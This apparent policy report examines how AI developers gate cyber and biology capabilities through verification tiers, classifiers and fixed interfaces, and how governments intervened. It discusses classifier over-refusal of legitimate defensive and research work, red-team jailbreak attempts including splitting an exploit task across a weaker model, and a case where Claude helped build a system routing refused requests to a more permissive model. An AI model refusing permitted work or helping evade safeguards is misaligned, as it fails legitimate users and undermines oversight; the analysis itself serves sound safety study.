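Defenders also differ in how securely they can handle the tool and in how many people depend on them. The maintainer of a popular operating system may both have strong security and protect many users. A small water utility is vital to its customers but may have nobody who can protect its login to the tool, so a developer might do better to give access to the company that supplies the utility's software. For the most dangerous capabilities, the model's operator could keep the model to itself and test other organisations' systems for them.

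Under the approval rule, a gatekeeper can accept a higher chance of harm from a defender whose work protects more people. When a misuse would do 100,000 times as much harm as a typical use does good, the gatekeeper should approve requests with a chance of harm below about 10 in a million. If a defender's work does 100 times as much good as a typical use, the limit rises to about 1,000 in a million. A defender's importance can also be easier to check than most claims about purpose, because outsiders can confirm that millions of people use an operating system. But the extra benefit comes only if people fix the flaws the defender finds, and users install the fixes, before attackers find the same flaws.

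### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software joined, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners could search their own software and open-source code for flaws, and run penetration tests.

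In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic therefore chose members by their importance and did not judge each search they wanted to run. It declined to name the new members, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had applied this standard consistently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying for access.

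Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. By early June, the original 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

Fixing flaws has been slower than finding them. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and in October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. The partners' head start may also be short, since Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools.

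### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic wanted to offer Mythos-level models to everyone, but on June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards to do so. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that it judged robust enough for general release. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the US government then restricted both Fable and Mythos for part of June.

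Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, explains how the model's cybersecurity block works. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic for signs of cybersecurity work and passes anything suspicious to a second language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. Blocked requests usually still go to Opus 4.8, an older model, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

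Fable withholds a substantial capability. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5.

Since version 5.1, Fable has let any customer look for flaws in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the form that computers run. Defenders normally have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary.

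Checking whether a user has the source code is a rough test of ownership that needs no paperwork, but it can be wrong in both directions. Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, including someone planning to attack it. A hospital that buys its patient-records software has good reason to look for flaws in it, but probably has only the binary.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Customers whose work Fable blocks can apply to one of the three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program, all of which include the Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes who can join each tier.

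| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Testing firms and in-house teams whose core work is offensive | Teams authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | Testing critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
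| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Users in a lower tier remain blocked from work that belongs to a higher one. In all three tiers, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable to its users), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also keeps its biology safeguards in place.

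An individual who wants Defense access shows photo identification, describes the work and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks make it harder to apply under a false name, but they reveal little about what the applicant will do.

Red Team access requires much more. If the hospital has its own penetration testers, it must name the team and its leader, and show that it has a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate. It must also provide evidence of the testers' skills, such as professional qualifications or a redacted report of an earlier test, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

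A smaller hospital that hires outside testers can't apply on their behalf. The testing firm has to join the programme and then get separate approval to work for clients. Its staff can use the model to examine the hospital's server, but the hospital receives only results the staff have reviewed. Anthropic can then deal with a firm that does such work every day, but the process adds delay and expense for organisations that may have little money for security.

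The Specialized tier has something close to a necessity test. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team access. Anthropic is moving the existing Glasswing members into this tier. The programme page gives no end date for approvals in any tier, whereas wiretap orders expire.

Several rules make it harder to share or steal access. In the two higher tiers, an organisation can add only people on the team named in its application. If it exceeds the user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces lose the looser safeguards until it is back within the limit. Defense customers must replace their API keys (passwords that let software connect to the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, they will have to stop using long-lived keys and use login methods that resist phishing.

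Anthropic controls resale largely through contract terms and monitoring. Customers who offer the model to their own clients without approval break the programme's terms and can lose access. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let those clients write their own prompts. It normally requires participants to let it retain data, which could help it notice unfamiliar users, but some organisations with exemptions can use the programme without retention.

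### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the company's access programme in February, two months before Project Glasswing. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, while organisations that wanted more permissive models could seek a limited partnership, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

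In April, OpenAI added more tiers and gave the highest one access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse fewer security tasks. It could analyse compiled programs without their source code, a type of work Fable still blocks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this wider release with Anthropic's, which then covered about 40 organisations.

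OpenAI updated the programme in May 2026 with *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*. It recommended the standard GPT-5.5 for most verified defenders and kept the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller group. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, the programme still blocked credential theft, malware deployment, methods for hiding inside a compromised system, and unauthorised attacks on other people's systems.

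In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers in Daybreak, its wider security programme (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). Daybreak Blue gives members general-purpose models for authorised defensive work, such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers more advanced defence as well as offensive tasks, and its members get the more advanced cybersecurity model (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). That model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, readily complies with requests for authorised vulnerability research (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*).

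OpenAI was more cautious with Astra, the model for which it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability. In September it planned a broad release but reserved the strongest cyber capabilities for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). A month later, Anthropic opened Mythos to individual researchers. The two companies' policies were quite different in April, but by October both had a strict tier for the riskiest work and a more open one for ordinary defence.

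Anthropic and OpenAI loosen safeguards in different ways. Anthropic gives vetted users the same underlying model with more permissive classifiers, so it can allow malware analysis for one customer and exploit development for another. OpenAI also trains separate models that refuse less. Because the permissiveness is part of the model, it is especially important to control which accounts can reach it.

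### Giving users a patch instead of the model

Most of these programmes let approved people write their own prompts. A provider can avoid some of the risk this creates by keeping the model behind a fixed interface that gives the user only a particular output, such as a patch or a security alert.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes two versions of this idea. In Claude Security, a business customer chooses code for Mythos to scan and receives a list of flaws. Each entry gives the flaw's type and severity, the model's confidence and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products. A user of one of these products might get a list of patches but would have no way to ask for an exploit.

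In October, Anthropic extended the idea to open-source software with OSS Scanner, a free service that uses the company's strongest models to regularly scan projects that sign up. Maintainers who lack the time or security training to run such a model can still use the results. They still have to fix the flaws it finds, so Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

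The hospital could use Claude Security to find and patch flaws in software it wrote itself, without proving its staff's qualifications. But it couldn't get the exploit it wanted for the records server. A fixed interface allows only one use, so nobody has to judge declared uses, but it doesn't help defenders who need something else.

Attackers can also use a list of flaws. Anthropic presents Claude Security as a way for customers to scan code they own, but doesn't explain in its announcement how it checks ownership. In the experiment by Saebo and colleagues, an AI agent could exploit many flaws even without a proof of concept. Someone who scanned a competitor's stolen code might therefore need only a weaker model to finish an attack.

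Even so, there is evidence that the interface withholds Mythos's most dangerous capability. Anthropic tested several models on roughly 830 entry points into open-source programs, asking them to find a flaw and then exploit it. Mythos 5.1 triggered at least a crash in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so they were about equally good at finding flaws. But Mythos 5.1 took control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. A scanning product lets users find flaws but withholds the ability to exploit them, which is where Mythos is clearly ahead.

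### What does each programme check?

The programmes check the person more thoroughly than they check each use.

| Arrangement | Person or organisation | Declared purpose | Right to work on the target | Each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | No special vetting | None required | Inferred roughly from source code or binary | Classifiers check the content |
| Claude Security | Business customers | Fixed by the product | Meant for the customer's own code | Only scans and suggested fixes |
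| Project Glasswing | Chosen for importance and security | Finding and fixing flaws | Partners' own systems and open-source code | Partners choose |
| Defense tier | Identity or business check | Description of the work | Own systems by default | Classifiers check the content |
| Red Team tier | Adds evidence of skill and background checks | Description of the work | Customer confirms that each test is authorised | Classifiers, with fewer blocks |
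| Specialized tier | Adds a review with the US government | Adds a reason why Red Team isn't enough | Applicant shows authority to test such systems | Classifiers, with fewer blocks |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Identity and trust checks | Defensive security work | Attacks on unauthorised systems banned | Safeguards check the content |

Apart from the fixed interface, the Specialized tier comes closest to use gating, but applicants still get approval for a kind of work rather than for a particular test on a particular machine. At the Red Team tier, the hospital's management is supposed to authorise the test of its records server, but Anthropic doesn't list the signed authorisation among the documents it wants to see before each test.

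### Have false refusals fallen?

When Fable launched, its classifiers interrupted a lot of routine defensive work. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable automatically diverted his requests about incident response, detection and basic forensics. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interruptions.

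Anthropic predicted that some users of Fable 5.1 would see about 60% fewer cyber interventions. That drop could partly reflect a looser rule, because the company had also begun to allow searches for flaws in source code. Better evidence comes from a sample of sessions that a language model had graded as purely defensive. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5.

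The safeguards can also affect work unrelated to security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), cites a footnote in Anthropic's results for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1, and the post says the cyber safeguards caused the gap on tasks that involved no cybersecurity. Because the two share the same underlying model, the comparison is an unusually direct measure of what ordinary users lose. Joining the programme reduces the problem, but Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block some permitted work.

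### How well do the safeguards resist attack?

Before launching the first Fable model, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets round the safeguards on many kinds of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. However, Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

Trajectory Labs, one of three organisations that tested Fable 5.1 in September's round, sent it more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to get exploits for publicly known flaws. It got no complete exploit from Fable alone and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions the testers obtained a working exploit, but only after a less capable model had supplied critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce similar results without Fable's help. Still, the sessions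 show that a classifier can apply its rules correctly to each request and fail to detect the purpose of the whole project.

10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful answers to none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. The true success rate on similar harmful questions could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic hired some of these testers and published the results itself, but the results are still fairly strong evidence that Fable's safeguards stop most attackers who lack unusual skill or patience.

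Those tests don't apply to vetted users, who work with looser safeguards, so more depends on whether the model itself detects suspicious requests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperates with misuse, and accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify, somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Someone who gained access by lying on the application might therefore find the model fairly easy to persuade.

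### Does the vetting work?

Anthropic tries to rely on evidence that impostors would find hard to fake. It prefers links to public registries and certification directories over screenshots, and it checks that the name on each document matches the applicant. A small testing firm without formal accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and evidence of recent work. An attacker in a hurry would struggle to meet these conditions, but one who had prepared for a year or worked at a genuine firm might be able to.

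An applicant who fails can reapply after seven days. That is fair to a firm that forgot a document, but it also gives a dishonest applicant several chances to learn what reviewers accept. It would be useful to know how many people apply repeatedly and how many of them eventually get in.

Anthropic's programme page gives target times for decisions and says that high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. The page doesn't give the number of applications, approvals, refusals or revocations, or how many approved users Anthropic later caught breaking the rules. The American wiretap system, despite its gaps, publishes how many requests judges approve.

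Anthropic could learn more by testing its own vetting, as the MIT researchers tested DNA companies with disguised orders. Outside testers could apply as fake security firms, and the share approved would estimate the false-approval rate. Other testers, at genuine approved firms, could start attacking dummy systems that their applications didn't cover. The time Anthropic took to notice would be the best available measure of how well it holds users to their declared purposes.

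## How do access programmes for AI biology capabilities work, and have they held?

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable in June 2026, security teams could already apply for looser safeguards, but most biologists couldn't. HLTH (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 was open only to Project Glasswing's members and selected biology researchers. Fable passed nearly all professional biology questions to a weaker model until Anthropic introduced a programme for life scientists in September, and it still does this for people who haven't joined it.

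### What an ordinary user gets

Suppose a scientist at a vaccine company asks Fable which changes in a virus would let it escape the company's vaccine. A safeguard classifier identifies the question as virology and sends it to Claude Opus 5, a model with less biological ability that Anthropic also sells to everyone. Anthropic calls this switch a "fallback".

A fallback to a weaker model gives the scientist more help than a refusal would. Under the approval rule, it reduces both the benefit of the answer and the possible harm, and nobody has to judge whether the scientist is honest. The protection depends on how much weaker the fallback model is. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't find anywhere else.

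Anthropic launched Fable with a very broad biology classifier because refining it first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

The narrower classifier that Anthropic introduced on August 7 cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Healthcare professionals got more help with clinical tasks, but the vaccine company gained little, because virology and other professional research still triggered a fallback. The 85% figure doesn't measure how many legitimate researchers the classifier still turns away. If, hypothetically, 850 of every 1,000 earlier fallbacks had been everyday health questions and the rest professional research, Anthropic could have achieved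 the whole reduction without letting through any research questions. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't publish the share it misses.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, while Fable was still blocking professional biology and drug development. Anthropic's own scientists had better access. *Claude accelerates protein design* reported their results from a combination of Mythos and Opus models while life science research was blocked in the company's most capable model. The results suggest that the fallbacks kept something useful from protein designers elsewhere.

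### Five projects with unclear purposes

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) helps explain why the company didn't simply unblock biology. It describes five research projects that Anthropic investigated. The people involved were working scientists. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

| Research | How the researchers reached Claude | What the biology safeguards did |
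|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A platform that hid its users' location | Blocked the requests about the grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Rented American servers and an anonymous email address | Kept the work on weak models |
| How the virus family that includes smallpox resists the immune system | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Allowed the requests |
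| Drugs derived from animal venom | From a region where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude | Allowed most requests |
| Redesigned toxins, for a national research programme | From a region where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude | Allowed most requests |

The work on the mosquito-borne virus could have led to better vaccines. Anthropic became suspicious because the grant application presented the researchers as civilians, although the work would take place at a military institute. Its investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. The platform made its traffic appear to come from the United States and used a zero data retention service to hide the content.

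The platform's developer saw academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals, and built a system that sent such requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the system's later code because the developer had described the job as reducing excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit papers that now emphasised what the altered virus had lost instead of what it had gained.

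The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes this to the safeguards on its stronger models, and estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 instead of a stronger model. That fits Anthropic's explanation, although a low price would also explain the choice.

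Opus 5 gave much more help with the smallpox-related project. One of the reseller's customers used it to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The classifiers didn't block the application because it proposed weakening a virus by removing a gene. But knowing how a virus resists the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that resistance. Questions blocked on Fable also go to Opus 5, so the people who ask them may still get a good deal of help with planning.

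The safeguards allowed most of the venom and toxin work by design. Anthropic built the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, but these researchers were experts designing new molecules. The venom researcher was looking for painkillers and antidepressants, but had also collected molecules that act on the targets of paralytic toxins. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. People running a weapons programme would want this vagueness, but a scientist protecting an unpublished idea might too.

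### What Anthropic did without knowing the purpose

Anthropic didn't establish the ultimate purpose of any of these projects, and some of the researchers might not have known it themselves. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

Biopreparat shows a weakness in use gating that better lie detection can't fix. A scientist in a similar programme today could declare vaccine research, answer every question truthfully and do exactly the experiments in the plan, and the provider would still have approved a harmful use. To avoid this, the provider would need to find out what the institution or its government intended, which the applicant might not know.

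In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions, which it could prove, so it didn't have to decide whether the science was legitimate. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in states it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

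A regional ban therefore blocks a lot of harmless research. The approval rule shows why a provider might accept that. If just one of the 35 efforts served a weapons programme, the chance of harm would be about 2.9%. Approving all of them would be worthwhile only if the harm from a misuse were less than 34 times the benefit of a legitimate project. The harm from a virus that could start a pandemic would far exceed that limit.

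The case for a flat ban is weaker for venom research, because venoms don't spread from person to person. It is also weaker when the model only tidies up data the scientists already have, because its help then adds little harm. A ban also protects nobody if users can return under new names, as the platform's operator did.

Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use areas, and that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through trusted access programmes. It wants these programmes to use account and institutional information and retained conversations. The five cases support the first conclusion well but are weaker evidence for the second. Everyone in them had avoided Anthropic's controls, so they don't show how people who had passed a check would behave.

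### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program in September. According to Anthropic, it gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop this access, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that life scientists apply for the current Mythos model through the same programme.

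Press accounts describe two kinds of authorisation. A standard authorisation covers a team and needs renewing every year, while a high-risk one covers a single project and needs renewing every six months. Anthropic then compares what the users did with the purpose they declared.

On these terms, the high-risk authorisation is closer to a warrant than anything in Anthropic's cyber programme, which approves a kind of work with no published end date. The vaccine company would have to name its project, so a later request about an unrelated virus would stand out. The standard authorisation is closer to identity gating, because it covers the team from one project to the next.

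Research projects are harder to define in advance than police searches. Police know which house they want to enter, but an unexpected result might lead the vaccine company to study a related virus it hadn't thought of when it applied. UK Biobank loosened its approvals partly because exploratory research doesn't fit a fixed question. Anthropic could let the company amend its declaration during the project, but it would need to respond to amendment requests quickly, or scientists would start describing their projects as broadly as possible.

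A six-month authorisation is much longer than the 30 days of an American wiretap order, but laboratory work is slow, and applying every month would be a heavy burden. Anthropic generally keeps conversations with Mythos-class models for 30 days. If that rule also applies here, a reviewer who waited until the renewal could read only the last month's conversations. To cover all six months, Anthropic would have to check use against purpose throughout the project or keep these users' conversations for longer.

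The comparison is also better at catching people who change their plans than people whose original plan was harmful. The venom researcher, who worked towards an explicit therapeutic goal, would probably have passed, and so would an honest scientist in a programme like Biopreparat.

In a necessity test, a reviewer would check whether a less capable model could do the job. The programme would suit this test because it covers three classes of model. A reviewer could start the vaccine company on Sonnet or Opus with looser safeguards, and allow Mythos only if the company showed where the weaker model had failed. The bird flu case suggests that this could reduce harm even when nobody knows the user's purpose, since the weak models gave the researcher little scientific help. Checking use against a declaration can't show whether Mythos was needed, because a team could use it exactly as promised for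 a task that Sonnet would have done just as well.

### Who reads the application?

Unlike a judge, who gains nothing from a search warrant, Anthropic earns money from the access it approves, in biology as in cybersecurity. In biology it may also compete with the applicant. Anthropic announced in October, in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), that it had begun its own drug discovery, including programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. It has also worked closely with six organisations developing medicines, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb.

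A small biotechnology company that wants a high-risk authorisation may therefore have to describe an unpublished project to a competitor, or to a competitor's research partner. Applicants who fear that Anthropic might misuse the information will reveal as little as they can, which makes their declarations harder to check and weakens the gate even if no misuse occurs. Anthropic could reduce the problem by keeping its drug developers away from the applications, or by having an outside body read them.

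The US government helped develop the programme, so the programme has had some outside influence. But helping to design a programme is different from deciding each application, as a judge must for a warrant.

Anthropic's remedies are the same for biologists as for other customers. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users it suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or end their access. None of these measures can take back an experimental plan that a user has already copied. But verification makes a ban more effective, because a vaccine company can't easily replace its name, laboratory or reputation, whereas a reseller's anonymous customer can return with a new email address.

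### OpenAI's biology programmes

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. It is separate from OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme. An institution asks its OpenAI account representative for an application. OpenAI then considers the intended use and several signs that the institution is safe and well run, including its biosafety and security controls.

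OpenAI gives approved institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but still blocks answers associated with weaponisation or other acute risks. Its usual policies still apply, and it monitors for abuse. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can significantly hinder researchers doing beneficial work.

OpenAI's programme is mostly identity gating with a question about purpose added. OpenAI considers what the institution wants to do, but its public description doesn't mention limiting access to a single project, setting an expiry date or asking why the standard model isn't enough. The vaccine company would have to disclose less than under Anthropic's high-risk authorisation, which would leave OpenAI with less to compare the company's later requests with.

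OpenAI starts with existing customers, which helps because it already knows something about them and has a contract to enforce. But this could exclude a university laboratory that has a strong scientific case and isn't already a customer. Anthropic's programme invites life science professionals to apply, which may be fairer to newcomers but gives its reviewers more to check.

### Is there evidence that the vetting works?

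None of the biological cases in the September misuse report involved Fable or Mythos. That is encouraging evidence about Fable's classifiers, which had been in public use for nearly three months when the report's coverage ended in August. It is much weaker evidence about vetting, because only selected biologists had access to Mythos then and the Life Sciences Verification Program hadn't yet opened. If press accounts of the program's terms are right, authorisations granted in September for high-risk projects won't come up for renewal until March 2027.

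The programme also depends on Anthropic judging correctly which projects are high-risk. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. For some other risks, such as the model acting autonomously, Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final version. The critique argues that independent checking is especially important in biology because Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and had become less confident in its own assessment.

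It also recommends giving the model more computing power during tests, or explaining why the existing amount is enough. A model with too little may do worse in a test than it would for a determined user. If Anthropic underestimates what Mythos can do, it could approve a whole team for a year when it should have reviewed a single project more closely.

*Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, raises a related difficulty with public tests, which can understate what an approved laboratory receives. SecureBio tracks models on tasks such as solving laboratory problems and writing code to run laboratory machines. Scores have clearly risen from one generation to the next, but some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their providers have made them refuse risky questions. Vetted users meet fewer of these refusals, so outsiders who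 want to know how much an access programme releases would need to test the version those users receive. SecureBio wants the federal government to help build the capacity to foresee such risks.

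## Who should decide who gets access?

The company that sells an AI model decides whether a hospital's security team can get an exploit from it, whereas police who want to carry out a search need approval from a judge who gains nothing from it. Critics would give decisions about AI access to the government or an independent body, and in June 2026 the US government took them over for a few weeks.

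### The developer

A developer can decide quickly and knows its own model. It can see what approved users ask for and cut them off when it suspects misuse. It also knows which jobs a weaker model could do, so it could apply a necessity test better than an outsider.

However, a developer profits from approvals while other people suffer most of the harm from its mistakes. Suppose it earns a fee F for each approved use, whether or not the use turns out to be harmful, and bears a share s of the harm H. It gains by approving whenever F is greater than q·s·H, or:

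q < F/(sH)

If F is a fifth of the benefit B, s is 1% and H is 100,000B, the developer gains from approving any use with a chance of harm below 200 in a million. Society gains only if the chance is below about 10 in a million. These numbers are invented, and a scandal could cost the developer far more than 1% of the harm. If the developer bore 20% of the harm, the two limits would match.

So far, AI companies have sometimes put caution ahead of revenue. When Claude Fable launched, Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, though this would divert some legitimate security work to a weaker model. But Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering going public at the time, and investors might be less willing to accept lost sales.

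Developers also decide which competing security firms get access. Axios points out that these firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now compete on access to models too. If Anthropic approves one firm and refuses its rival, it can change which of them wins customers, even if it judged both applications honestly. Anthropic's own scanning product, Claude Security, may compete with some of the applicants.

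Biology raises the same problem. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic opened a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area where Claude will control robots. Anthropic says the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery and that the company isn't competing with drug and biotechnology companies. Deutscher suggests that Anthropic may license its discoveries to drug companies instead of selling medicines itself. Even then, it would compete with any applicant that hoped to license a treatment for the same disease.

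Some security experts think the stakes are too high to leave the decision to companies. In a commentary published by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Vivek Chilukuri calls it untenable for national security to depend on the goodwill of a few firms that can choose whether to involve the government before a release.

### How the government restricted three models

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 gave agencies until August 1 to design a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary review process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under this process, developers would let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer would choose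 these partners together. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, according to a summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department acted without waiting for the new process. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

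Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence if a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick used both in a new way. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that giving customers remote access to software isn't an export unless the customers also receive the underlying technology or code. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

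The government gave little justification for the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak that consisted essentially of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

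Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, agreed. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. O'Brien quotes him as saying that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the action had a factual basis. Officials may have had stronger evidence, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government hadn't published the order or its reasons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but that wouldn't explain why the order covered every foreigner in every country.

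On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. This let Anthropic restore the model for a group of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable, which has stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. The decision makes some sense as identity gating if officials trusted a short list of organisations more than classifiers that anyone could try to get round.

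OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 Sol model the same day. At the government's request, it gave access to only about 20 customers, whom it didn't name. Officials approved them one by one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that Sol didn't reach its Critical threshold for hacking ability, and that it was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. OpenAI accepted the limits as the best route to a wider release, but objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and shouldn't become "the long-term default".

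The limits didn't last long. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on June 30, 18 days after the first order, Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence for either model. OpenAI launched Sol more widely in July. By then the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had evaluated the model, and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026).

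### Is the government a neutral judge?

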